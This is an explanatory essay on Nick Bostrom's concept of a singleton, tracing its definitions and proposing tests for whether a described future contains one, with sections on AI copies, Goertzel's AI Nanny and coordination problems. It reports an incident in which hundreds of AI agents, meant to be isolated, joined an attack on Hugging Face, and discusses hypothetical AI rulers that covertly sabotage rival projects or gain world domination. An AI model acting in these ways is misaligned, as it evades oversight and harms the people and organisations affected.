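# The singleton in Bostrom and Kurzweil, and how to tell whether a future contains one

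## What Bostrom means by a singleton

A singleton, in the sense the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the word, is a world order in which a single agency makes the decisions at the highest level. It could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a planet ruled by one immensely capable machine. Life would be very different under each, but in all of them nobody within reach is both independent of the top agency and strong enough to defy it.

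The word "singleton" is easy to confuse with "singularity", the inventor Ray Kurzweil's name for a coming period of extremely fast technological change. Some readers think Kurzweil's singularity ends with one intelligence in charge of everything, which would be a singleton. This interpretation may be right, but checking it against his texts requires a clear definition of a singleton.

### The definition of 2006

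The standard text is *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005), a note of a few pages that appeared in the journal *Linguistic and Philosophical Investigations* in 2006. Bostrom takes the word from set theory, where a singleton is a set with only one member, and applies it to a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". He adds that the agency's powers would include the ability to prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and to exert effective control over major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory.

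Besides requiring an agency, this wording can be read as setting three conditions: control, uniqueness and persistence. Bostrom does not list them himself.

Control is almost word for word Bostrom's power over the major features of the domain. It is an ability, so an agency that could set tax rates everywhere but chooses not to still has it. It covers only major features, so an agency can leave most of daily life alone and still have it.

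A singleton is unique because Bostrom defines it as a "single" agency at the "highest level" that can prevent external threats. By his definition, a government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies or alien civilizations lay within reach. Many singletons could exist in one universe, provided they were too far apart to affect one another. Singletons are therefore always counted relative to a domain, which has to include every power that could reach it.

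Persistence is the ability to keep preventing threats over time. An agency that can stop rivals from arising, inside or outside, can stay on top, though whether it must be able to stay there for ever is a further question. Uniqueness and persistence therefore draw on the same power, but they need separate names because an agency can have the first without the second. For example, the only country with a decisive new weapon might face no serious rival this year but have no means of stopping one next year.

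Bostrom writes that these abilities would be "among" the singleton's powers, so his definition strictly requires only a single agency at the top, and the powers describe what such an agency would be like. Later summaries make both powers part of the definition, as *Singleton* does on the wiki of the online forum LessWrong. This seems fair, because it is hard to see how an agency could be the highest if it could neither steer its domain nor hold off a challenger.

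Bostrom groups a world republic and a machine ruler under one term because, he argues, all possible singletons share one essential property, the ability to solve global coordination problems. A coordination problem is a situation in which independent agents, each acting for itself, produce a result that they all want to avoid. In an arms race, for example, each state arms because the others do, and they all end up poorer and in more danger, even if no war follows. Bostrom also discusses a race to colonize space, citing a model by the economist Robin Hanson in which, without a singleton, competing colonizers burn up resources that they might have shared. A species that can solve such problems may, in the long run, develop very differently from one that cannot, and Bostrom thinks this difference is large enough to justify having a term for it.

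Bostrom uses "singleton" sometimes for the whole world order and sometimes for the agency that runs it, as when he calls a superintelligent machine a singleton. It is clearer to use "singleton" for the order and "agency" for whatever makes decisions within it.

### How the idea developed

Bostrom says in a footnote that the 2006 note is a write-up of informal remarks he published in 2002. But he had defined the term on a mailing list by 1998, and was working on a related idea in 1997.

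That thought was the track hypothesis. In *Attractors and Values*, a mailing-list post from February of that year, Bostrom (1997) considered the claim that all advanced civilizations tend towards one common state and found it too vague. He proposed instead that the possible futures fall into a small number of bundles, and that the futures within each bundle end in much the same place. He illustrated this with a story he called somewhat ludicrous. Suppose that in every civilization like ours one of two religions, A or B, is bound to emerge. Each gives its followers such zeal and cohesion that they dominate their own culture, use new technology to win converts elsewhere, take over the Earth, and finally set about turning the cosmos into whatever their faith values most. Such a world has two possible end states, or attractors. A track is a course of development that leads to one of them and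 that a civilization is unlikely to leave once on it.

The argument behind the story doesn't depend on religions. As technology and understanding improve, people become better able to make reality fit their desires and to change the desires themselves. If influential agents hold only a few desires at the highest level, the world may have only a few states it can settle into. By July, Bostrom (1997) had narrowed down whose desires would count. He wrote in *Re: After the Singularity* that one could argue that the higher-order desires of the influential people in the society that builds the first superintelligence will determine everything that follows, in a sphere growing outward from the Earth.

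The hypothesis reached a wider audience in 1998. Hanson, in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, describes how he invited 34 people to comment on the singularity as the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge understood it. Thirteen did so, Vinge replied, and an open discussion followed on the Extropians mailing list from 6 to 20 September. The reprint in *The Transhumanist Reader* (2013) attributes the comment that presents the track hypothesis to Bostrom and titles it "Singularity and Predictability". Bostrom disputed Vinge's claim that nobody can know anything about the world after the singularity. He wrote that if several independent agents are competing in that world, economic rationality should let us predict some of their behaviour. He added in brackets, about these competing agents, "which I suspect there might not be".

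He gave no argument for the suspicion there. It is also separate from the track hypothesis, which is about where history ends up, not how many powers take it there. History could be stuck on one track even with a dozen rival powers, and a single agency might still have a wide choice of goals. The two ideas overlap in the 2006 note, where Bostrom allows that a singleton could form if all sufficiently advanced cultures came to accept fundamentally the same values, the kind of convergence he had been writing about in 1997.

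During the list discussion, Bostrom (1998) defined a singleton in *Re: List of Zone Barriers*, a post of 8 September, as a power that faces no external competition and is constrained only by physical nature and its own standards. He was correcting Eliezer Yudkowsky, another contributor, who had associated the idea with an absence of competition. Bostrom replied that this could mislead, since a singleton might choose to have a tooth-and-claw ecology within it. The definition excludes only competition between the singleton and anything outside it.

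Two months later, in a post of 22 November, Bostrom (1998) wrote that he was still looking for a really good definition. He clarified that the concept does not imply a single mind, has more to do with global efficiency, and does not specify what the efficiency is for. The global goal could be to let everyone pursue their own goals free from coercion. Peter McCluskey replied that the right name for it was then "noncoercive world government", and that the phrase probably sounded odd because it would be hard to satisfy all of Bostrom's wishes at once.

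McCluskey had a point, since "world government" is a natural name for a singleton if it is a power without competitors that keeps order and otherwise leaves people alone. Bostrom later addressed this by making the concept more abstract. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), he describes an order with only one independent decision-making power at the highest level, and adds that this power need not be a world government. He also argues there that a singleton could hold evolutionary pressures in check and so prevent agents that care only about reproduction from taking over. The 2006 note replaces "power" with "agency", in a sense broad enough to include a shared, self-enforcing moral code.

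### The looser wording of 2014

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) goes further in the same direction. His examples of possible singletons are a democracy, a tyranny, a dominant AI, a set of global norms with effective means of enforcement, and an alien overlord. He writes that their defining characteristic is simply being "some form of agency that can solve all major global coordination problems". In 2006 he had treated this ability as a property that all singletons share, but here he makes it the definition and omits the power to prevent threats.

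For rivals on Earth, the 2006 and 2014 wordings give much the same answer if the later one is read strictly. Suppose every state has handed arms control and the settlement of space to a treaty organization, which resolves each dispute for as long as its members go along with it. Suppose also that one large member could leave and win the war that followed. The organization cannot prevent threats to its supremacy, so by the 2006 wording there is no singleton. Read strictly, the 2014 wording requires an agency that solves all major global coordination problems. Keeping a powerful member inside the agreement is one of those problems, perhaps the hardest, and the organization cannot solve it, so there is no singleton by that wording either.

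The definitions differ more over rivals from beyond Earth. An agency might coordinate all of humanity perfectly and still be helpless against an alien civilization within reach. It would have solved every *global* problem, in the plain sense of the word, but it would not be a singleton under the 2006 wording.

The EA Forum's entry on the term gives a third definition, which requires humanity to behave roughly like a coherent agent. This captures the agency condition well, but it leaves out outside powers and does not specify how long the coherence has to last. The 2006 wording is the most useful of the three for judging particular cases, because one can check its parts separately. The 2014 wording can then be used to check the result. If an agency seems to meet every condition but the world is still stuck in an arms race it cannot end, the assessment contains a mistake.

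### Superintelligence, singularity and other near neighbours

A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. This definition covers what a mind can do, but not how many such minds there are or whether any of them rules. Ten rival superintelligences would make a multipolar world, meaning one with several independent powers at the highest level. A world republic of ordinary humans could be a singleton without any superintelligence.

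An intelligence explosion is one way superintelligence might arise. The mathematician I. J. Good named the idea in 1965, reasoning that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. *Superintelligence as superethical* (Petersen 2016) summarizes the version in Bostrom's book, in which a machine with intelligence like ours would soon design smarter versions of itself, and these would design smarter ones still. A singleton might result if one project went through this process far ahead of all others, but it need not if several went through it side by side.

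"Singularity" is harder to define because writers use it for different things. In his 1998 comment, Bostrom separated three meanings: a point at which technological development becomes extremely fast, the creation of superhuman artificial intelligence, and a point beyond which we can predict almost nothing. None of these specifies how many powers there would be. In *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (1993), Vinge expected humans to have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and the human era to end shortly afterwards. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom credits Vinge's essay and later writings by Kurzweil and others with popularizing the idea.

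Kurzweil, whom Bostrom (2009) introduces as an "inventor and writer", wrote *The Singularity Is Near*. Its opening chapter, *The Six Epochs* (Kurzweil, 2005), defines the Singularity as a future period in which technological change is so rapid, and its impact so deep, that it irreversibly transforms human life. Kurzweil reasons from exponential trends. By his models, the rate at which we change our fundamental technical approaches doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century will bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the pace of the year 2000. He notes that the growth rates stay finite, though they will look like a rupture in history to unenhanced humans. He expects the process to culminate in a merger of human thinking with technology, and later in the book he sets the date at 2045. Because his definition concerns the speed and depth of change, a world divided among many rival powers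 could satisfy it.

The related concept McCluskey had in mind is world government, which Bostrom calls one type of singleton among many. But neither term implies the other. A self-enforcing moral code could create a singleton without any government in the ordinary sense, and a world government that could not put down a determined secession would not be a singleton, because it would lack the power to protect its own supremacy.

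A hegemon is the strongest of several independent states. It may write most of the rules and win most disputes, but the other states keep their own armies and policies, and together they may be able to thwart it. No coalition could do that to a singleton. A monopoly is even less like a singleton, since a firm that is the only seller in its market normally answers to a state that can tax it or break it up. A firm that no state could control would be a different case, but because of its power rather than its market share.

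### The tests in order

To judge whether a described future is a singleton, one can put four questions to the description:

1. Agency: does anything make and carry out decisions for the whole domain in a coordinated way?
2. Control: can that agency determine the major features of the domain, whether or not it chooses to?
3. Uniqueness: is there any independent power within reach, on Earth or off it, that could threaten the agency or thwart its plans?
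4. Persistence: can the agency prevent new threats, from inside and outside, and so remain supreme?

The question of agency has to come first, because the other questions are about the decision-maker. A clear failure on any question rules out a singleton. Often the answer will be unclear, because people who write about the far future tend to describe what minds and machines will be able to do and may never mention who could overrule whom. A text that leaves this open does not settle whether its future is a singleton, however powerful the beings in it are.

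A description of a future can pass every test for a singleton and still be far-fetched, so estimating the odds that a singleton will ever form requires separate arguments. Bostrom puts those odds at better than even.

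## Finding the single decision-maker

A good way to find the decision-maker is to imagine a dispute. Suppose two regions in this future claim the same asteroid, or two machines need the same energy for different projects. If the dispute ends with an answer that holds for everyone, whatever produced that answer is the candidate. It may be a person, a parliament or a computer. In Bostrom's more abstract cases, it is a set of values or rules that nobody in particular administers.

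### Rulers, parliaments and alliances

The simplest case is a world dictatorship in which the dictator's word is final. A dictator who can do nothing without five generals is effectively one member of a committee. The committee could still be the single agency, provided it has some way of settling its disputes without civil war.

A democratic world republic makes decisions through elections, legislation and court rulings. No citizen controls the result, and usually no official does either. The decision-making agency is the state as a whole, acting through its constitution.

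If the ruler is a superintelligent machine, the decision-making procedure consists of the machine's goals and the planning it uses to pursue them. Bostrom stipulates that no other entity could threaten this machine's existence or thwart its plans. With a weaker machine, one has to ask who can overrule it. If a government can switch it off or rewrite its goals, and would do so whenever it disliked a decision, the government is the decision-maker, even if the machine is much cleverer.

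Bostrom's list also includes a "transcending upload", a human mind copied into a computer and enhanced until it became superintelligent. If such an upload achieved world domination, its own deliberation would be the decision procedure, much as a dictator's would be. But unlike a dictator, it could run many copies of itself, and they might come to disagree.

A stable alliance of leading powers is harder to assess. *The Future of Human Evolution* describes how one might arise from a war over resources among many kinds of advanced beings. Human alliances shift over time, but more advanced beings might be able to scan one another's minds and control their own motivation, and so bind themselves to one side permanently and verifiably. Rival coalitions would bargain for the support of those who had not yet joined until one coalition won, and its members could never desert it. Bostrom considers this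 alliance a kind of singleton because it would in effect be a global regime that could enforce basic laws on its members.

Permanent commitment doesn't settle how the alliance makes decisions, since members who cannot leave might still reach deadlock. Bostrom's alliance needs a coordinated policy to stop internal developments from toppling its constitution, and he suggests separate tax codes for different kinds of beings and perhaps a ban on creating the most dangerous ones. The alliance needs a council, a vote or an agreed formula to set those taxes, and without one it is only several powers that have promised not to fight.

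### When a group decides as one

Philosophers have tried to specify what makes a group of people a single agent. Drawing on *Group Agency* (2011), his book with Philip Pettit, List (2021) gives three conditions for an intentional agent in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*. The agent has states that represent how things are, which serve as its beliefs, it has states that motivate it, which serve as its goals, and it can act on its surroundings to pursue those goals in line with those beliefs. A company can satisfy all three conditions, with accounts and market reports as its beliefs, targets as its goals, and staff who carry out the plan.

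List counts a group as an agent only if we have to treat it as one to explain what it does. Economists treat firms this way, and theorists of international relations often model the United States and the Soviet Union during the Cold War as two rational players in a game. Workers on strike, or villagers who cooperate to provide some public good, may coordinate and share intentions, but in List's view the agents are still the individuals.

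The same test works for a whole world. Anyone trying to predict events in 1962 did far better by considering each superpower's goals than by treating the whole world as one agent with its own goals, so there was no single agency at the top. In a singleton, treating the world as one agent would be useful for predicting events.

List adds that members of a group agent can disagree deeply and even have lasting power struggles. This doesn't rule out the group's agency as long as we still need to treat it as an agent to explain its overall behaviour. Bostrom similarly writes that a singleton "need not be monolithic" and could contain an enormous variety of independent agents with their own goals, as a liberal democracy does. According to *The Future of Human Evolution*, a singleton has to be a monolith only in the trivial sense that it has some mechanism for solving its internal coordination problems.

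A ruling machine could be almost undetectable in daily life. Bostrom imagines one that only enforces background conditions such as security and otherwise leaves its inhabitants alone. It might use evolutionary algorithms to increase the diversity among them, if that served its goals. He warns against assuming that a singleton must be as rigid as a large human bureaucracy, or as prone to micromanaging. A story about a lively and quarrelsome future is therefore no evidence against a singleton. The reader has to find out whether a single decision-maker settles the quarrels that reach the highest level.

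### Shared values and moral codes

If all advanced cultures converged on the same values, Bostrom would count those values, together with everyone who holds them, as an "agency" in his broad sense. Shared values would not be enough by List's standard, because people can share intentions without forming a group agent.

Whether shared values unify cultures depends partly on what the values are. Two cultures that both believe "my people should own as much territory as possible" agree in one sense, but they will fight. Values unify only if they favour the same outcome, whoever brings it about. Even then, beliefs can differ. Suppose every culture wants to deflect an asteroid heading for Earth, but two of them calculate separately and push it in opposite directions. They fail because nothing combined their separate judgments into one plan.

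But convergence would make this easy to fix. Cultures that want the same outcome would lose little by letting a common office choose the plan, so they would probably set one up. Convergence is therefore a strong starting point for an agency, which exists once the shared values lead to a coordinated course of action.

Bostrom explicitly requires such coordination in his other case without a government, a self-enforcing moral code. The code might have followers favour one another, for example by trading with each other first. Enough agents have to accept it, and it has to be feasible to monitor and enforce compliance. Holdouts then miss out on the favours, so joining may be in their interest. Each new follower makes joining more attractive for the rest, until everyone has adopted the code.

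Whether an agent does best by following the code depends heavily on how well the others detect pretenders. Suppose that an agent loses 10 units a year by following the code, and would gain 50 if everyone gave it preferential treatment. If 30 per cent of agents follow the code, a new follower gains 15 and loses 10, so joining is better than staying out. But if the followers catch only half of all pretenders and give those they catch nothing, a pretender can expect to gain 7.5, while an honest follower is left with 5. At that detection rate, honesty is the best choice only when more than 40 per cent follow the code. If they catch fewer than one pretender in five, an agent does better by pretending even when everybody else is honest.

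So Bostrom's "sufficient number" of followers could be large, and the incentive he describes doesn't help to recruit the first ones, who need some other motive, such as conviction. Enforcing the code is also a burden, and each follower would rather leave it to the others. The code would therefore have to treat failure to enforce it as a breach. *The Future of Human Evolution* describes a code with provisions for its own stability and enforcement, and this rule may be one of them.

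Universal adoption alone doesn't make the code an agency. A universal language would also be self-enforcing, since anyone who refused to speak it could talk to nobody, but it wouldn't make decisions. Bostrom also requires the code to be prescriptive enough to produce "effectively coordinated goal-oriented behavior at the level of world society". A code of honesty and mutual favour would probably fail this condition, because two great powers could follow it and still build weapons against each other without lying or breaking a promise. A code that capped every arsenal and obliged all followers to act against anyone who exceeded the cap would come much closer, because it would amount to a single policy on arms.

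New situations are a harder test of whether a moral code is a single agency. If someone invents a weapon that the rules do not mention, the followers must all reach the same verdict, either because the principles are clear enough or because everyone accepts the ruling of some court. If they instead split into rival schools and enforce their different readings on one another, the code is no longer a single agency. One can reasonably call a moral code an agency if it would lead its followers to one joint response to a problem its founders had not foreseen, though few codes in history would come close to meeting that standard.

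### Is the concept too broad?

Bostrom's definition covers both a dictator and a moral code because, he argues, all singletons can solve global coordination problems. The definition may seem too broad to be useful, since the two differ in most of the ways that people living under them would care about, such as how cruel the order is, how quickly it can change course and whether anyone can remove those in charge. Bostrom accepts that singletons could be good, bad or neutral.

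This is a good reason to have the term. We often classify things by what they do. "Money" covers both gold coins and entries in a bank's computer, which are physically unalike, and economists could hardly manage without the word. But the reply only works if everything we call a singleton really has the ability, and such a broad notion of agency makes it easy to apply the term without showing that it does. If a future world happens to be at peace, one can always claim that a shared norm of peace is governing it.

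One can test whether something coordinated a lasting peace by asking what would have happened in different circumstances. If the peace lasted only because nobody had anything to gain from war that century, nothing was coordinating the world, and a new source of conflict would show this. If a norm against war would have united everyone against an aggressor, that norm is much more plausibly an agency.

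### Many copies of one AI

It is hard to tell whether a world run by many copies of the same AI model has a single decision-maker. A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it responds to input. A developer can load the same weights onto thousands of computers at once, and people may be inclined to count all the copies as one agent.

Sharing weights does not by itself make copies of a model a single decision-maker. The copies tend to respond alike to the same input, but in use they receive different instructions and evidence. For example, when a chess program plays against itself, each side picks moves to beat the other.

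*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) opens with a scenario set in San Francisco in 2027. Three competing AI reservation systems make phantom bookings to secure as many seats as possible for their users, and the restaurants' AIs respond by overbooking. Fully booked restaurants end up with empty tables, and hundreds of people cannot dine. Running all three reservation systems on identical weights might not change the result, because each would still be trying to get seats for its own users.

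Copies of one person could become rivals in the same way, competing for the same scarce resources. *The Future of Human Evolution* describes uploads who copy themselves without limit. Their numbers grow faster than the economy, so average income falls until they can no longer afford to copy themselves often.

To form one agency, copies would need goals that concern the same outcome, rather than each copy's own task or survival. They would also need a way to settle disagreements, because copies that have seen different evidence will sometimes reach different conclusions. One copy could have the authority to assign the work, or the copies could vote.

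Bostrom sketches a two-member version in a footnote to the same paper. An upload about to modify its own mind could first make a copy of itself and give the copy the power to reverse the changes, within a certain time, if the copy judged them to be for the worse. By then the two minds would differ and might disagree about whether the change was an improvement. The arrangement works because they agreed beforehand that the copy's judgment would decide.

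Identical copies can coordinate more easily than strangers because each can predict fairly well what the others would do in its place. If they all face the same choice with the same information, they may settle on the same action without communicating. This becomes less reliable as their instructions and experiences diverge. If all the copies obey one company that can retrain them at will, the company is the decision-making agency and the copies carry out its decisions.

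Unity can also be partial. The AI evaluation organization METR examined an example in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Cotra (2026), one of the investigators, writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents joined in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face, even though the agents were supposed to be isolated from one another.

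### The argument that intelligence will be plural

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) predict in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, an essay in *Science*, that advanced intelligence will take the form of a society, which may seem to make a singleton less plausible. They call the picture of the singularity as a single titanic mind almost certainly wrong. They argue partly from history, writing that primate intelligence grew with the size of social groups, that language then let knowledge accumulate across generations, and that writing, law and bureaucracy created institutions that could coordinate for longer than any one member was involved. They consider the system more intelligent than the Sumerian scribe who kept its grain accounts, because he did not understand the economic function of those accounts.

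Evans and colleagues also cite their own experiments on the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. As these models work on a problem, they produce something like a debate, in which claims from one perspective are questioned and checked from another. The researchers deliberately prompted and strengthened this kind of conversation and found that it partly accounts for the models' greater accuracy on hard tasks. Models rewarded only for correct answers also came to do more of it. Evans and colleagues expect the pattern to spread to agents that split into copies, give them subtasks and recombine the results, and eventually to billions of humans working with an even larger number of AI agents.

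Others are less sure. *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future* (2026), a scientist's friendly but sceptical blog post about the essay, calls the coming breakthrough of collective superintelligence one of the AI industry's narratives. In *From AGI to ASI*, Leibo, Dafoe and colleagues (2026) treat large collectives of agents as only one of four possible routes from human-level AI to superintelligence, alongside scaling up existing systems, a change of paradigm, and AI that recursively improves itself.

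Even if Evans and colleagues are right about how intelligence grows, their argument doesn't settle how many agencies there will be at the top. A model that debates with itself still gives one answer. Their examples of collective agents are corporations and states, and a state of millions of people is one agency. They want AI systems in different branches of government to check each other and private companies, as when a labour department's AI audits a firm's hiring algorithm. But separating powers divides one government's work without creating several governments. The historical argument may favour unification, since at each step individuals became parts of a larger unit. The essay is evidence against one form of singleton, the lone machine that outgrows everyone else, but much weaker evidence against a world republic full of AI agents.

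Trivedi and colleagues make a different complaint, about what they call a "solipsistic" approach, in which developers build and test an AI as if the world did not react to it. In the standard mathematical model of decision-making, an action *a* in situation *s* leads to a new situation *s′* with a fixed probability, P(*s′*|*s*, *a*). But once a system is in use, people, institutions and other AIs observe its policy (its way of choosing actions) and adapt to it, so the probabilities depend on the policy. A system that aggressively exploits patterns in past data gives everyone a reason to behave differently, which destroys those patterns. Trivedi and colleagues conclude that a superintelligence built this way is unlikely to be cooperative, however well it performs on fixed tasks.

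They call one of the assumptions behind this approach "singleton framing", meaning the habit of designing a system as a lone optimizer that treats other agents as part of its environment. The name is confusing because this is a fault in a design, whereas Bostrom's singleton is a world order. Either can exist without the other, since ten rival powers could each build such a system and a world republic could do without one.

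Trivedi and colleagues also consider the objection that one well-aligned system, whose goals are those its makers intended, would be safer than many interacting systems that might collude or race to the bottom. They reply that the lone system would still meet other actors once it was in use, though its makers had designed it as if no other actors existed. If its goals were slightly wrong, there would be no independent check on it. Bostrom has the same worry about singletons, in which "all the eggs are in one basket".

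These are reasons to fear a badly designed ruler, but they do not show that there will be several powers at the top. People can dodge taxes and exploit loopholes even under a supreme machine, and it would have to adapt its rules as any government does. Trivedi and colleagues' own recommendation might lead to a singleton. They define cooperation as the process by which a society selects beneficial equilibria (stable patterns of behaviour) and avoids harmful ones, and they allow for competition within it. If such a process covered the whole world and its results always prevailed, it would be a decision procedure at the highest level, though they do not draw this conclusion.

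### Counting minds and counting agencies

Readers looking for a singleton in a described future often count minds when they should count decision-making agencies. A network that merges all thought may still contain many agencies, because minds can share every thought and still want different things. Two people may compete for the same asteroid, for example, even if each knows exactly why the other wants it. Kurzweil's machines can join together and separate again, so their joining does not by itself show that they act as a single agency.

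A future with thousands of cultures or machines pursuing their own goals may still have a single decision-maker. A federation of ten thousand planets with ten thousand religions can be a single agency if its court can end any dispute that matters. If two of the planets can ignore the court and fight, the federation is not a single agency, even if everyone in it has the same religion.

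## Testing for control

A singleton needs more power than a court that can end any dispute between planets, because such a court may only be able to rule on the cases brought to it. Bostrom's two examples of the major features a singleton controls, taxation and the allocation of territory, are matters that sovereign states now decide for themselves.

Influence is not enough for control. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, helps countries develop civilian nuclear power and withholds that help if it concludes that they are trying to build bombs. The governance researcher Assadi describes this in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* as one of the weak rewards and penalties available to global organizations, and thinks that such organizations would become a world government if they could enforce their decisions directly. The power to destroy may not be enough for control either.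 North Korea's economy is about a twentieth the size of South Korea's, but Assadi notes that its nuclear weapons and the artillery it could fire at Seoul give it far more than a twentieth of the influence. These weapons let North Korea deter an attack without giving it the power to set South Korea's taxes.

Bostrom doesn't list every feature that counts as major, but his claim that all singletons can solve global coordination problems suggests a working test. If leaving something to independent powers would create such a problem, a singleton must be able to control it. This test requires control over the size of arsenals but not over the colour of passports.

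### Power held in reserve

An agency can have this much control and hardly use it. Bostrom's nearly undetectable machine is one example. In *Superintelligence* he describes another, a singleton that strictly limits its own use of power, perhaps only enforcing certain treaty rules or libertarian principles.

People living under either of these might see no sign of it until somebody did something it didn't allow. Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014) hosted an online reading group's discussion of the book, where one participant asked how anyone would notice a singleton that interfered so little. Another, Sebastian Hagen, imagined an AI whose goal was to let human development continue normally except for blocking existential catastrophes. If a secret project tried to build a dangerous rival, this AI would sabotage the project or contain the result, and it might only need to tamper with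 the hardware. Outsiders could easily mistake this for an ordinary engineering failure.

Whether an agency has control in reserve therefore depends on what would happen if someone defied it. The agency would have to learn of the defiance and act in time. *The Future of Human Evolution* suggests that a singleton could allow novelty and experiment because it could still intervene if a development turned malignant. But the same paper estimates that a population of uploads might double in days or less. A world parliament that met twice a year would have no real control over such a population, even if its constitution granted that control.

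Limits that an agency places on itself are harder to assess. Suppose designers build a machine that will only ever enforce a fixed list of treaty rules. It has the physical means to collect taxes from everyone, but never will. If somebody invents a weapon that the treaties don't cover, the machine will do nothing while the world arms itself. It fails the working test, even though it is strong enough to stop the arms race. Bostrom's self-limiting singleton passes only if its rules are broad enough to cover new dangers, or it can change them when it has to.

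### The AI Nanny

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel has proposed a machine that would keep some of its power in reserve and use much of the rest. Goertzel (2011), in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, describes a system about as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes, with access to surveillance systems worldwide and control of a huge number of robots. It would help to abolish disease, involuntary death and scarcity, and prevent the development of any technology that threatened its ability to do its job. Within 200 years it would have to hand over control to a more intelligent AI. His 2012 journal article, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, presents such a machine as a way to delay the singularity, either forever or until humanity better understands how to bring about a good one.

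Goertzel thinks voluntary restraint would fail. He expects that if the United States stopped developing AI, synthetic biology and nanotechnology, China and Russia would see an opportunity rather than follow its example. He accepts that the Nanny would "sort of" require a world government. Either one party would install the Nanny without asking the others, or the most powerful governments would have to cooperate much more closely than they do now.

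The Nanny's robots and surveillance would give it enough power to meet the condition of control. But Goertzel's design also includes a strong inhibition against doing anything that a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew about it in advance, which leaves it in doubt whether the Nanny meets the condition. Suppose that most people want a technology that the Nanny considers a threat to its work. Goertzel's list of goals, which he calls a simplified sketch, doesn't rank the inhibition above or below that work. If the majority always prevails, the Nanny shares control with the public, and the two together are the agency at the top.

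*Nanny AI*, a short encyclopedia entry on the proposal, cites an objection from Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon. They suggest that making a Nanny safe would mean solving most or all of the problems of making a "Friendly" AI, one that remains good for humans however intelligent it becomes. Goertzel disagrees because the Nanny would not be allowed to improve itself rapidly, and he thinks the hard part is preserving goals through radical self-improvement. They disagree about whether anyone could build a safe Nanny, but an unsafe one could have just as much control.

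### Arms races

Bostrom names four coordination problems that may be particularly important for humanity's future, and solving them requires somewhat different powers. In an arms race, states that would all gain from disarming often can't reach or keep an agreement. Assadi, drawing on the political scientist James Fearon, gives two reasons why even perfectly rational states can fail at this.

States have private information they can't safely share. The United States, for example, may find it hard to prove that it could retaliate after a nuclear attack without revealing something that would help an enemy prevent it. States can also cheat on inspections. In 2015 a programming contest asked for software that would appear to check honestly whether an object was a nuclear warhead, but would secretly pass fakes. The winning program could accept an object with only a tiny amount of nuclear material,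 so a state using it could have taken credit for dismantling weapons it still had.

States also can't bind themselves to keep a bargain. Suppose two countries agree that the first would have a 60 per cent chance of winning a war between them. They could avoid the war by giving the first country 60 per cent of the disputed resources. But those resources would make it stronger, and nothing would stop it from making new demands, so the second country may prefer to fight now.

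A singleton would have to be able to find hidden weapons, including kinds nobody has built before, and make the strongest party keep its promises. In the example, it would guarantee the weaker country its 40 per cent. It wouldn't need to own every weapon if it could stop others from using theirs to change the settlement.

### The race to colonize space

Bostrom takes his second problem from Hanson's colonization model. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) describes "seeds" that land at "oases" such as stars, build up resources there and launch more seeds. Hanson assumes that whoever reaches an oasis first keeps it, because it is hard to see how anyone could enforce property rights in unreached places against colonists travelling at a substantial fraction of the speed of light.

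Let *N* be the number of seeds that a colony launches, and *A* the number it has to launch for one, on average, to survive the journey. If there are still plenty of free oases, each colony will have an average of *G* = *N*/*A* successors. If *G* is greater than 1 for the colonies at the frontier, they multiply while keeping up with it. Some of them could then launch their seeds a little earlier, accept having fewer successors, and pull ahead. Their descendants would become the new frontier. This can continue until *G* falls to 1, when the leaders are moving as fast as they can without dying out. If one seed in a million survived, a frontier colony would then have to launch a million seeds to replace itself.

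Colonists who would rather stay and build a lasting civilization fall behind, and others claim the next stars. A colony that slows down on its own cannot change this. But the model applies to fewer cases than Bostrom's brief summary suggests. It requires that colonists' values vary or change enough for selection to act on them, that colonies decide for themselves, and that the process has gone on for a long time. Hanson compares the frontier to a wildfire that consumes the kindling but leaves slow-burning trunks mostly untouched, so large resources could remain after the frontier passes.

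The length of each jump also matters. *Space races*, a paper on settling the universe quickly, points out that Hanson's colonists travel short distances, so selection has many generations in which to act. Settlers who crossed much longer distances would go through few generations and use limited resources, and competition might lead them to different strategies. In a later essay, Hanson (2008) writes that our descendants' behaviour will depend on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era.

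To prevent the race, a singleton would have to allocate territory before anyone reached it and enforce the allocation across light years. Sending police after a colony that broke the rules would be impractical. *The Future of Human Evolution* proposes giving every colonist a fundamental desire to obey the singleton's basic laws, including one requiring that all descendants share this desire. The singleton could postpone colonization until it could do this reliably. It would therefore have to exercise most of its control over distant space before the ships left.

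### Inequality after a breakthrough

A state, an elite group or even one person might gain a decisive technological lead and use it to harm everyone else or take an enormous share of the world's resources. Bostrom calls a lead large enough for complete world domination a decisive strategic advantage.

Suppose ten states are each equally likely to make a breakthrough worth 100 units of wealth. Each can expect 10 units on average, but nine will get nothing. Most would probably prefer a guaranteed 10, so they have good reason to agree beforehand to share. But the winner would gain 90 units by breaking the agreement, and the breakthrough might make the winner too strong for the others to punish. Since all the states can foresee this, none can rely on the agreement, and each has a reason to race.

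A singleton would have to be able to tax the winner, or take charge of the technology before it made the winner too strong to tax. Bostrom thinks a singleton created in advance could distribute the benefits more fairly. If there were none, the winner might form one itself. It could then end the inequality, but might not want to. A world dictator who keeps everything still meets the condition of control, which is why Bostrom argues only for a singleton "of a good type".

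### Harmful evolution

*The Future of Human Evolution* is mostly about the fourth problem, that competition might gradually eliminate everything we care about. The argument starts with agents that Bostrom calls eudaemonic, which are conscious and enjoy things like humour, love, art and sport for their own sake. These tastes helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, but they may not do the same for our descendants.

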